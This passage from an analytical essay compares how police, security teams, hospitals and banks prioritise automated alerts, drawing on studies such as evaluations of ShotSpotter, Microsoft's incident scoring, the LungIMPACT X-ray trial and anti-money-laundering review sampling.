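SoundThinking, the company that sells ShotSpotter, disagrees. Its *Does ShotSpotter increase response times to other 911 calls?* cites research in which police and ambulances reached gunshot victims more than 30% faster and sensors detected gunfire a median of 93 seconds before the first call. Both findings concern responses to gunfire, so they don't rule out longer waits for other callers. A police force that sends cars to gunshots first should expect faster responses to gunfire and longer waits for everyone else.

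Faster responses to gunfire could be worth the delay if they saved lives or solved crimes. Piza's *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* reports that police in Chicago and Kansas City stopped closer to the gunshots when they responded to a sensor alert, and that they recovered more guns in the areas with sensors. But the sensors had no effect on fatal or non-fatal shootings, or on the share of gun crimes that police solved. The evaluation used more than 15 years of data to compare areas with sensors to similar areas without them, so a single unusual year is less likely to distort its results than those of a shorter comparison.

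Chicago then allowed the opposite test when it switched off its sensors in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that, in beats that had had sensors, police then responded an average of 4.2 minutes faster to the most urgent calls not involving gunshots. Response times fell citywide, but faster in those beats, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026).

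The fall in response times fits Topper's results, but the 4.2-minute figure probably overstates the effect of the shutdown because it includes the improvement that the rest of the city also had. The analysis also compared the six months before the shutdown, mostly spring and summer, with the six months after it, mostly autumn and winter. If the beats with sensors are especially busy in summer, their response times would have fallen more than those elsewhere even if the sensors had stayed on. A comparison with the same months a year earlier would help to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the season. The analysts also could not tell whether responses to gunfire had become slower, because the police data did not always distinguish sensor alerts from calls.

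### What the written rules changed

The gunshot rules had the clearest effect on what police responded to, and also the clearest drawback. Because police must respond to these alerts immediately, people who call about something else wait longer. Chicago's sensor alerts had no visible backlog, so a researcher who looked only at those alerts would have concluded that the police were keeping up.

For child abuse reports, urgent flags and risk ratings probably bring some serious cases forward, but a backlog remains among lower-rated reports and suspects. No published study compares how many children police reached using these priorities with how many they would have reached without them. Number-plate and watchlist rules mainly limit which alerts police receive. They work best when the reasons for the alerts differ greatly, as with a kidnapping and an unpaid insurance premium.

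I02 would have gained least from copying the gunshot rule. Treating all twenty burglary alerts as urgent would have taken cars from the accidents and robberies that already kept his stations busy, and he would still have had to choose which street to send the first car to.

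## How hospitals, security teams and banks sort automated alerts

Computer security analysts, hospital staff and bank investigators regularly get more plausible alerts than they can deal with at once. Most work from a list that software has sorted by some kind of score. I02 had no such list. The score usually determines which cases wait, so it matters whether it is right and what happens to the cases at the bottom.

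### The queue in a computer security team

Large organisations run programs that monitor their networks and raise an alert when they detect signs of a break-in. Junior analysts check the alerts and pass the serious ones to more experienced colleagues. According to *SherAgent* (2026), one team receives thousands of raw alerts a day. Hundreds of high-priority alerts remain after filtering and removing duplicates, and each takes an analyst 10 to 20 minutes to check. Checking 300 alerts a day at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of more than nine analysts.

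Security software often groups related alerts into an incident, so one attack does not appear as fifty separate items. This still leaves too many incidents. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, cite earlier work in which large organisations had up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them.

The three Microsoft researchers distinguish prioritising incidents from validating them, because even a real incident can rank last if it poses little threat compared with the others.

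### What security analysts open first

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security team members and interviewed 21 from seven teams. In the survey, 58% said they processed alerts according to what they knew about normal activity on the network, and 47% said they went by the severity rating, so some evidently did both. In the interviews, analysts said they looked first at alerts from tools they trusted.

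One reason analysts open some alerts before others is that experience has taught them which tools to trust. One interviewee had a customer who sold drop tables, presumably the fold-down kind. "Drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alert about an attack. An analyst who has closed that alert many times has good reason to open others first, but he will also be slow to notice a real attack on the database.

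In 2013, a new detection tool at the American retailer Target detected intruders' software and raised a high-risk alert. A team in Bangalore passed the alert on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the tool's alerts at the time.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a fourteen-month study of a university's security team, describes analysts combining formal procedures with local knowledge of systems, users and recurring alerts. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) asked five junior analysts to think aloud while each investigated four lists of twenty alerts. The researchers had planted one attack in each list. The analysts investigated in different ways and often relied on assumptions without looking at all the relevant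 evidence. They had to classify every alert, so the experiment could not show which ones they would have dropped on a busy day.

Many teams have playbooks, which set out the steps for handling a particular kind of alert and whom to call. A playbook mainly helps once an analyst has opened an alert. Like the checklist for burglary alerts, it deals with one alert at a time.

Firms that monitor other companies' networks have two further problems that I02 would have recognised. One interviewee told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts were afraid not to report an alert to the customer, so they reported a lot of them. Another said that his firm could only notify customers and had no authority to shut down a connection. Analysts on in-house teams can consult a manager more directly, and in one team the manager sat three feet away.

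### How a risk score combines severity, asset value and context

A severity rating leaves many ties. If 60 of 200 incidents are rated "high" and the team can investigate only 20, the rating alone cannot decide which. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of research since 2015 by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), describes the usual remedy, a score that combines the alert's severity with the importance of the affected computer and the context. The context includes whether the user has been behaving unusually and whether the traffic comes from an address that attackers have used before. To rank alerts on the payroll server higher, the software needs a record of which machine that is. Ndichu and colleagues say that organisations without an inventory of their computers are unlikely to benefit much.

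Microsoft's system breaks each incident down into features, such as a high severity rating, a known attack technique or an affected computer of special importance. The score is a sum over these features:

score = sum of (rarity of the feature × damped count of the feature)

Rarity is the logarithm of the number of past incidents divided by the number that had the feature, with one added to each number. The count is damped so that repetition adds less and less. In a simplified version that ignores the length of the incident, a feature that appears *f* times counts as

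*f* × (*k* + 1) ÷ (*f* + *k*)

where *k* is a constant. If *k* is 1.2, one appearance counts as 1 and ten appearances count as 1.96.

Suppose that, of a million past incidents, 200,000 had a high severity rating and 1,000 involved a domain controller, the server that checks users' passwords. With natural logarithms, the rarity of a high rating is about 1.6 and that of a domain controller is about 6.9. Two incidents with high ratings are waiting.

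| Incident | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The same high-severity alert ten times on an office laptop | 1.6 × 1.96 | 3.2 |
| One high-severity alert on a domain controller | 1.6 + 6.9 | 8.5 |

Sorting by severity would leave the two tied, and sorting by number of alerts would put the laptop first. The score puts the domain controller first, and because it is a sum, the program can show the analyst which features put it there.

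Rare features are not always dangerous. A badly written rule at one company may attach an unusual label to harmless events, so Microsoft's researchers can multiply a feature's rarity by a number from 0.1 to 2. They mostly use this to make features count for less.

To test the ranking, experts reviewed the top ten incidents at each of 1,000 customer organisations and judged that 92.8% of them belonged there. After the launch, the researchers compared the new order with sorting by severity across 473,000 daily queues. With the new order, analysts interacted with the details of alerts 5.8% more and viewed them 17.5% more often.

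These are a vendor's results for its own product. They suggest that analysts found more incidents worth opening, but don't show whether analysts stopped more attacks. Reviewing only the top ten would also miss an urgent incident ranked fortieth. The researchers have published expert priority ratings for 9,980 incidents from 499 queues, which should help outsiders test other rankings.

### How much of the evidence comes from live teams

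Ndichu and colleagues sorted the 87 main studies in their survey by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Studies | Live teams or their real alerts | Public test data | Limited data or simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 87 | 9 | 65 | 13 |
| The 26 on triage and prioritisation | 2 | 19 | 5 |

In a survey of research on how to order the alert queue, only two studies, about one in thirteen, used real alerts from a security team. One of the two shares authors with the survey. They disclose this and had colleagues without a conflict of interest rate that study.

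Test data are a particular problem for research on ranking alerts. Many public datasets label network traffic as an attack or as harmless. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a program recognises attacks, but not whether it puts the most urgent alert first, because the datasets don't record what analysts decided or how long they took. A program can therefore do very well in published tests and still be of little help to a team with nine analysts and 300 alerts.

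Ndichu and colleagues recommend that future studies count only as many top-ranked alerts as staff can handle in a day. They also recommend comparing each new method with simple alternatives, including sorting by severity and random order. A ranking would then have to beat at least something close to I02's method.

### Two patients who need a nurse at once

Hospital wards have a written rule for many of their warnings. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score. A nurse gives the patient up to three points for each of six measurements, such as breathing rate and pulse, and adds two if the patient needs extra oxygen. A total of five or six calls for an urgent review, and seven or more calls for an emergency response.

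If one patient scores eight and another scores five at the same moment, the nurse goes to the first and asks a colleague to see the second. If both score seven, the rule doesn't rank one above the other, but she can look at both within a minute and may find one sitting up and talking and the other grey and confused. She can also call in an emergency team. The score only has to be good enough to decide where she looks first. I02 could not check alerts this way, because looking at two streets would not show which one a burglar was about to visit.

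The rule also protects patients who score low. A patient with a score of zero gets new measurements at least every twelve hours, and one who scores five gets them at least every hour. If the first score was misleading, the next will often correct it. A burglary alert that I02 put aside got no second assessment, unless he happened to return to it before it expired.

### X-ray lists in a new order

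Radiologists have traditionally read scans roughly in order of arrival, except those a doctor has marked as urgent. Software can now analyze each image first and move suspicious ones up the list. Early results often showed large time savings. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites another in which the time to diagnose unexpected blood clots in the lungs of cancer patients fell from several days to 91 minutes. In emergency departments, however, the average time to a report on bleeding in the brain fell only from 75 minutes to 69. Reordering probably helps most when a dangerous scan would otherwise wait in a slow routine list, since emergency scans are already read quickly.

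In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues simulated a university hospital's X-ray list and identified the main danger of automated sorting. They warned that if the software misses a critical finding, it sends the X-ray to the end of the list, where the patient can wait dangerously long for a report.

Suppose 80 X-rays are waiting, a radiologist reads ten an hour, and the twelfth shows a collapsed lung. Reading in order of arrival, the radiologist reaches it after a little over an hour. Now suppose software moves X-rays it marks as suspicious to the front. It marks 30 X-rays, including four of the eleven ahead of the collapsed lung, but misses the collapsed lung itself. That X-ray drops to 38th place and waits nearly four hours, or longer if the software marks new arrivals as suspicious in the meantime. Baltruschat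 and colleagues tested a way to counteract this effect. A hospital could, for instance, move any X-ray to the top once it has waited for a set time.

### A trial with 93,326 X-rays

These early studies measured how soon someone noticed or reported a finding. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, which tested whether patients also got a diagnosis sooner. The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff requested at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024.

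The software analysed every X-ray, and the radiologist could always see its markings. A random draw decided for each weekday whether the software would also flag suspicious X-rays for immediate reading. The trial therefore tested the effect of the reading order separately from any help the software gave with reading the images.

| Median time from the X-ray | Usual order | Suspicious X-rays first |
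|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Reports came about 13 hours sooner, a difference far too large to be due to chance. None of the other differences was statistically significant, and the cancers were no less advanced at diagnosis. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals in this setting should not use the software to reorder their lists.

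Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days. After the report, patients still had to wait for a CT scan (the median wait in England was 15 days), and then for appointments and further tests. The researchers think limited capacity for these later steps probably explains the result. In an earlier study by some of the same people, staff reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. In LungIMPACT, only 88 CT scans took place on the same day as the X-ray when the software reordered the list, and 84 when it did not.

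I02 faced the same kind of bottleneck. On a Friday night when the stations near the city centre had no car to spare, even a perfect ranking of his twenty alerts would not have made one available.

### Patients at the bottom of the list

The trial followed 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer. The software had found nothing abnormal on the X-rays of 55 of them, about one in ten. In 22 of these cases, the radiologist or reporting radiographer noticed something anyway, and the median time to diagnosis was 50 days. In the other 33, the radiologist or radiographer found nothing either, and the median was 177 days. When both the software and the human reader had found an abnormality, the median was 38 days.

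The reordered list did not cause most of that delay. The figures combine days with and without reordering, and some of the tumours may have been too small to see at the time. The difference between 50 and 177 days suggests how much depends on someone reading the low-ranked X-rays properly. A radiologist who has learned that the software is usually right might read them less carefully, but the trial was not designed to measure this.

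Ordinary urgency labels have the same weakness. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* describes a test of software on 848 stomach tissue samples in Wales. Doctors had marked 34 of the 40 cancers as urgent, but the other six were in the routine backlog, where the median wait reached 26 working days at the slowest site. In a simulation, the software moved all six to the front on the first day, along with 23 samples wrongly flagged as cancer. The software did not change the order in which laboratories read the samples, so nobody has shown that the six patients would have done better.

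A newer hospital study reports much larger time savings than LungIMPACT. For *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), Sridharan, Png and colleagues had eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. At least four weeks later, the same radiologists read them again in an order set by software, which also helped write the reports. The average time to finish a critical X-ray, counted from the start of the reading session, fell from 711 minutes to 42.

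But the time for normal X-rays fell almost as steeply, from 826 minutes to 88. If the software had only changed the order, moving some X-rays forward would have moved others back. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something else, probably the help with writing. Reordering may also have contributed, since critical X-rays took 86% as long as normal ones in the first session and 47% as long in the second. The study included only 28 critical X-rays and did not track what happened to the patients.

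### Suspicious accounts and fixed staffing

Banks have to watch for money laundering, and their software flags accounts with unusual patterns, such as a series of cash deposits just below the amount the bank must report. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes three options for the analyst, who can decide that the alert has an innocent explanation, have the bank keep watching the account, or open a case that could end in a report to the authorities.

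The number of analysts is fixed in the short run, so a score determines which accounts they review. *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (2026) presents two measures of how well this ranking works. Precision is the share of reviewed accounts that turn out to be suspicious, and yield is the share of all suspicious accounts that the review catches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flagged accounts belong to launderers and the bank can review 100. If the 100 highest-scoring accounts include 30 of those 50, the precision is 30% and the yield is 60%. Reviewing 100 accounts at random would catch five launderers on average, for a precision of 5% and a yield of 10%.

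The bank also has to decide whether to rank single payments or customers. A customer who made one very strange transfer comes first if the bank ranks payments, but someone with fifty slightly strange transfers may rank above him if it ranks customers. The team could therefore investigate different people depending on a choice someone made when setting up the software.

The best ranking can also depend on how many accounts a bank has the staff to review. *DOiT* (2026) compares two ways of ordering accounts at every list length from 100 upwards, and its central claim is that a program can rank money flows better than another and still choose accounts for review less well. In an invented example, program A puts 40 launderers in its first 100 places and 55 in its first 300, while program B puts 30 in its first 100 and 80 in its first 300. Program A is therefore better for a bank that can review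 100 accounts, and program B for one that can review 300.

Payment fraud is closer to the burglary problem, because an alert about an instant payment soon becomes worthless. *PixSim* (2026) describes a simulation in which a limited number of analysts work through such alerts and some expire before anyone sees them. One of its policies lets fewer alerts through as the queue grows:

share of payments that raise an alert = normal share ÷ (1 + 0.25 × waiting alerts per analyst)

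The share of alerts that gets through falls to half its normal level when four alerts are waiting per analyst, and to a quarter when twelve are waiting. I03 did roughly the same by hand when he tightened the criteria in busy weeks.

This policy always takes the highest scores of the past hour or two. In the simulation, it did worse than a policy that applied a threshold to the estimated probability of fraud. With half the usual number of analysts, the share of losses was 0.40 under this policy and 0.31 under the threshold policy. Because it takes a fixed share, it raises alerts even in an hour with hardly any fraud, and those alerts take up time that analysts need when a wave of fraud arrives. The size of the gap depends on the simulation's assumptions, and no bank's analysts took part.

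### Why some banks check accounts with low scores

A bank that reviews only the highest scores never finds out what it missed. The missing reviews also affect the next version of the score, if the bank builds it from past reviews. Suppose the first version gave low scores to student accounts. Nobody reviewed those accounts, so the records contain no laundering through them, and the new version gives them low scores too.

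Some banks also review a random sample of the alerts that score below the cut-off, a practice they call below-the-line testing. Suppose a bank has 10,500 alerts in a month. Analysts review the 500 with the highest scores and find 100 suspicious accounts. They then review 200 of the remaining 10,000, drawn at random, and find three more.

| | Alerts | Reviewed | Suspicious accounts found | Estimated total |
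|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Low scores | 10,000 | 200 | 3 | 150 |

Three out of 200 is 1.5%, which suggests about 150 suspicious accounts among the 10,000 with low scores. The ranking therefore probably caught only 100 of about 250 suspicious accounts, even though it looked good because one in five of the reviewed accounts was suspicious. With only three cases in the sample, the true number among the low scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 430. Even so, the bank now knows that it is missing a substantial number, and if all three are student accounts, it has an idea where to look.

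The sample has to be random for this to work. If analysts picked 200 low-scored accounts that seemed odd to them, they might find ten suspicious ones, but they could not use that rate to estimate how many of the other 9,800 are suspicious. Ideally, analysts also should not know which accounts come from the sample, because they may look less closely at an account if they know it has a low score.

Sampling low-scored accounts means that the bank detects fewer suspicious ones overall. If it can only do 500 reviews a month, it might review the 450 highest scores and 50 accounts chosen at random from the rest. Suppose 8% of the accounts in places 451 to 500 are suspicious. On average, the bank would then give up four cases a month and find fewer than one in the sample. In nearly half of all months the sample would contain none, and the bank would learn very little from it. Over a year, though,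 it would review 600 low-scored accounts and find about nine suspicious ones.

### What I02 lacked

Four conditions make it easier to choose among alerts: a graded score, known outcomes, a written rule, and authority over the people or equipment needed to respond. The fields differ in which of these they have.

| | Graded score | Known outcomes | Written rule | Authority over resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
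| I02's burglary alerts | No | Burglaries yes, patrols no | Only for judging single alerts, if at all | He could pass alerts on but not assign cars |
| Security team | Yes | For incidents that analysts investigate | Playbooks, mostly for single alerts | Over analysts' own time, but often not over the network |
| Hospital ward | Yes | Usually within hours | Yes | Nurses can call an emergency team |
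| X-ray list | Yes, often in a few levels | Often after weeks or months | The software sets the order | Over reading, but not over CT scans |
| Bank | Yes | For reviewed accounts, and only partly | Cut-offs and a review limit | Over analysts' own time |

I02 had no score, although his force or the developer could probably have produced one. PRECOBS uses about five years of past burglaries, and when a force first adopts it, most of these predate any alert patrols. If 400 of these burglaries matched three triggers and another burglary followed 80 of them, the risk for that group would be 20%. If 1,000 matched two triggers and another burglary followed 100 of them, the risk would be 10%. An analyst could have sorted twenty alerts by these figures without any machine learning. This would have given him a default order, which is what most security analysts and radiologists start from, though not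 an estimate of where a patrol prevents the most burglaries. Security teams often lack a written rule for choosing among alerts too, but an analyst with no better idea can start at the top of the list.

A bank usually learns nothing about an account it does not review. Police do find out which neglected burglary alerts were right, because residents still report burglaries on streets that were not patrolled. But police cannot tell whether a burglary would have happened on a street they did patrol. A bank therefore needs to review a random sample of low-scoring accounts, while a police force that has started ranking alerts needs to leave a random sample of the highest-ranked ones without extra patrols. Withholding patrols is much harder to justify to residents. The German experiment was easier to defend because it withheld alerts before anyone had shown that patrols prevent burglaries.

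I02's position was most unusual in terms of authority. Security analysts, radiologists and bank investigators mainly decide the order of their own work, whereas I02 was choosing a week of work for other people. If a security analyst's first alert turns out to be harmless, the analyst has lost 15 minutes and opens the next one. I02 could not have known whether he had chosen well, even after a quiet week. The security firms that can only notify their customers come closest to his situation.

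The comparison also fails because most of these lists only affect how soon someone looks at a case, and the case can still be examined later. Radiologists eventually read the low-ranked X-rays, and a laundered payment leaves a record that an investigator can examine next month. Of the examples here, only the instant-payment alerts expire as burglary alerts do.

Finally, burglary analysts have far fewer cases to learn from. Microsoft recalculates its rarities every day from 30 days of incidents at many organisations. Stuttgart accepted 131 alerts in the winter of the experiment. If 21% of them were followed by another burglary, the same rate as for the withheld alerts, an analyst would have had about 28 alerts followed by another burglary on which to base a ranking.
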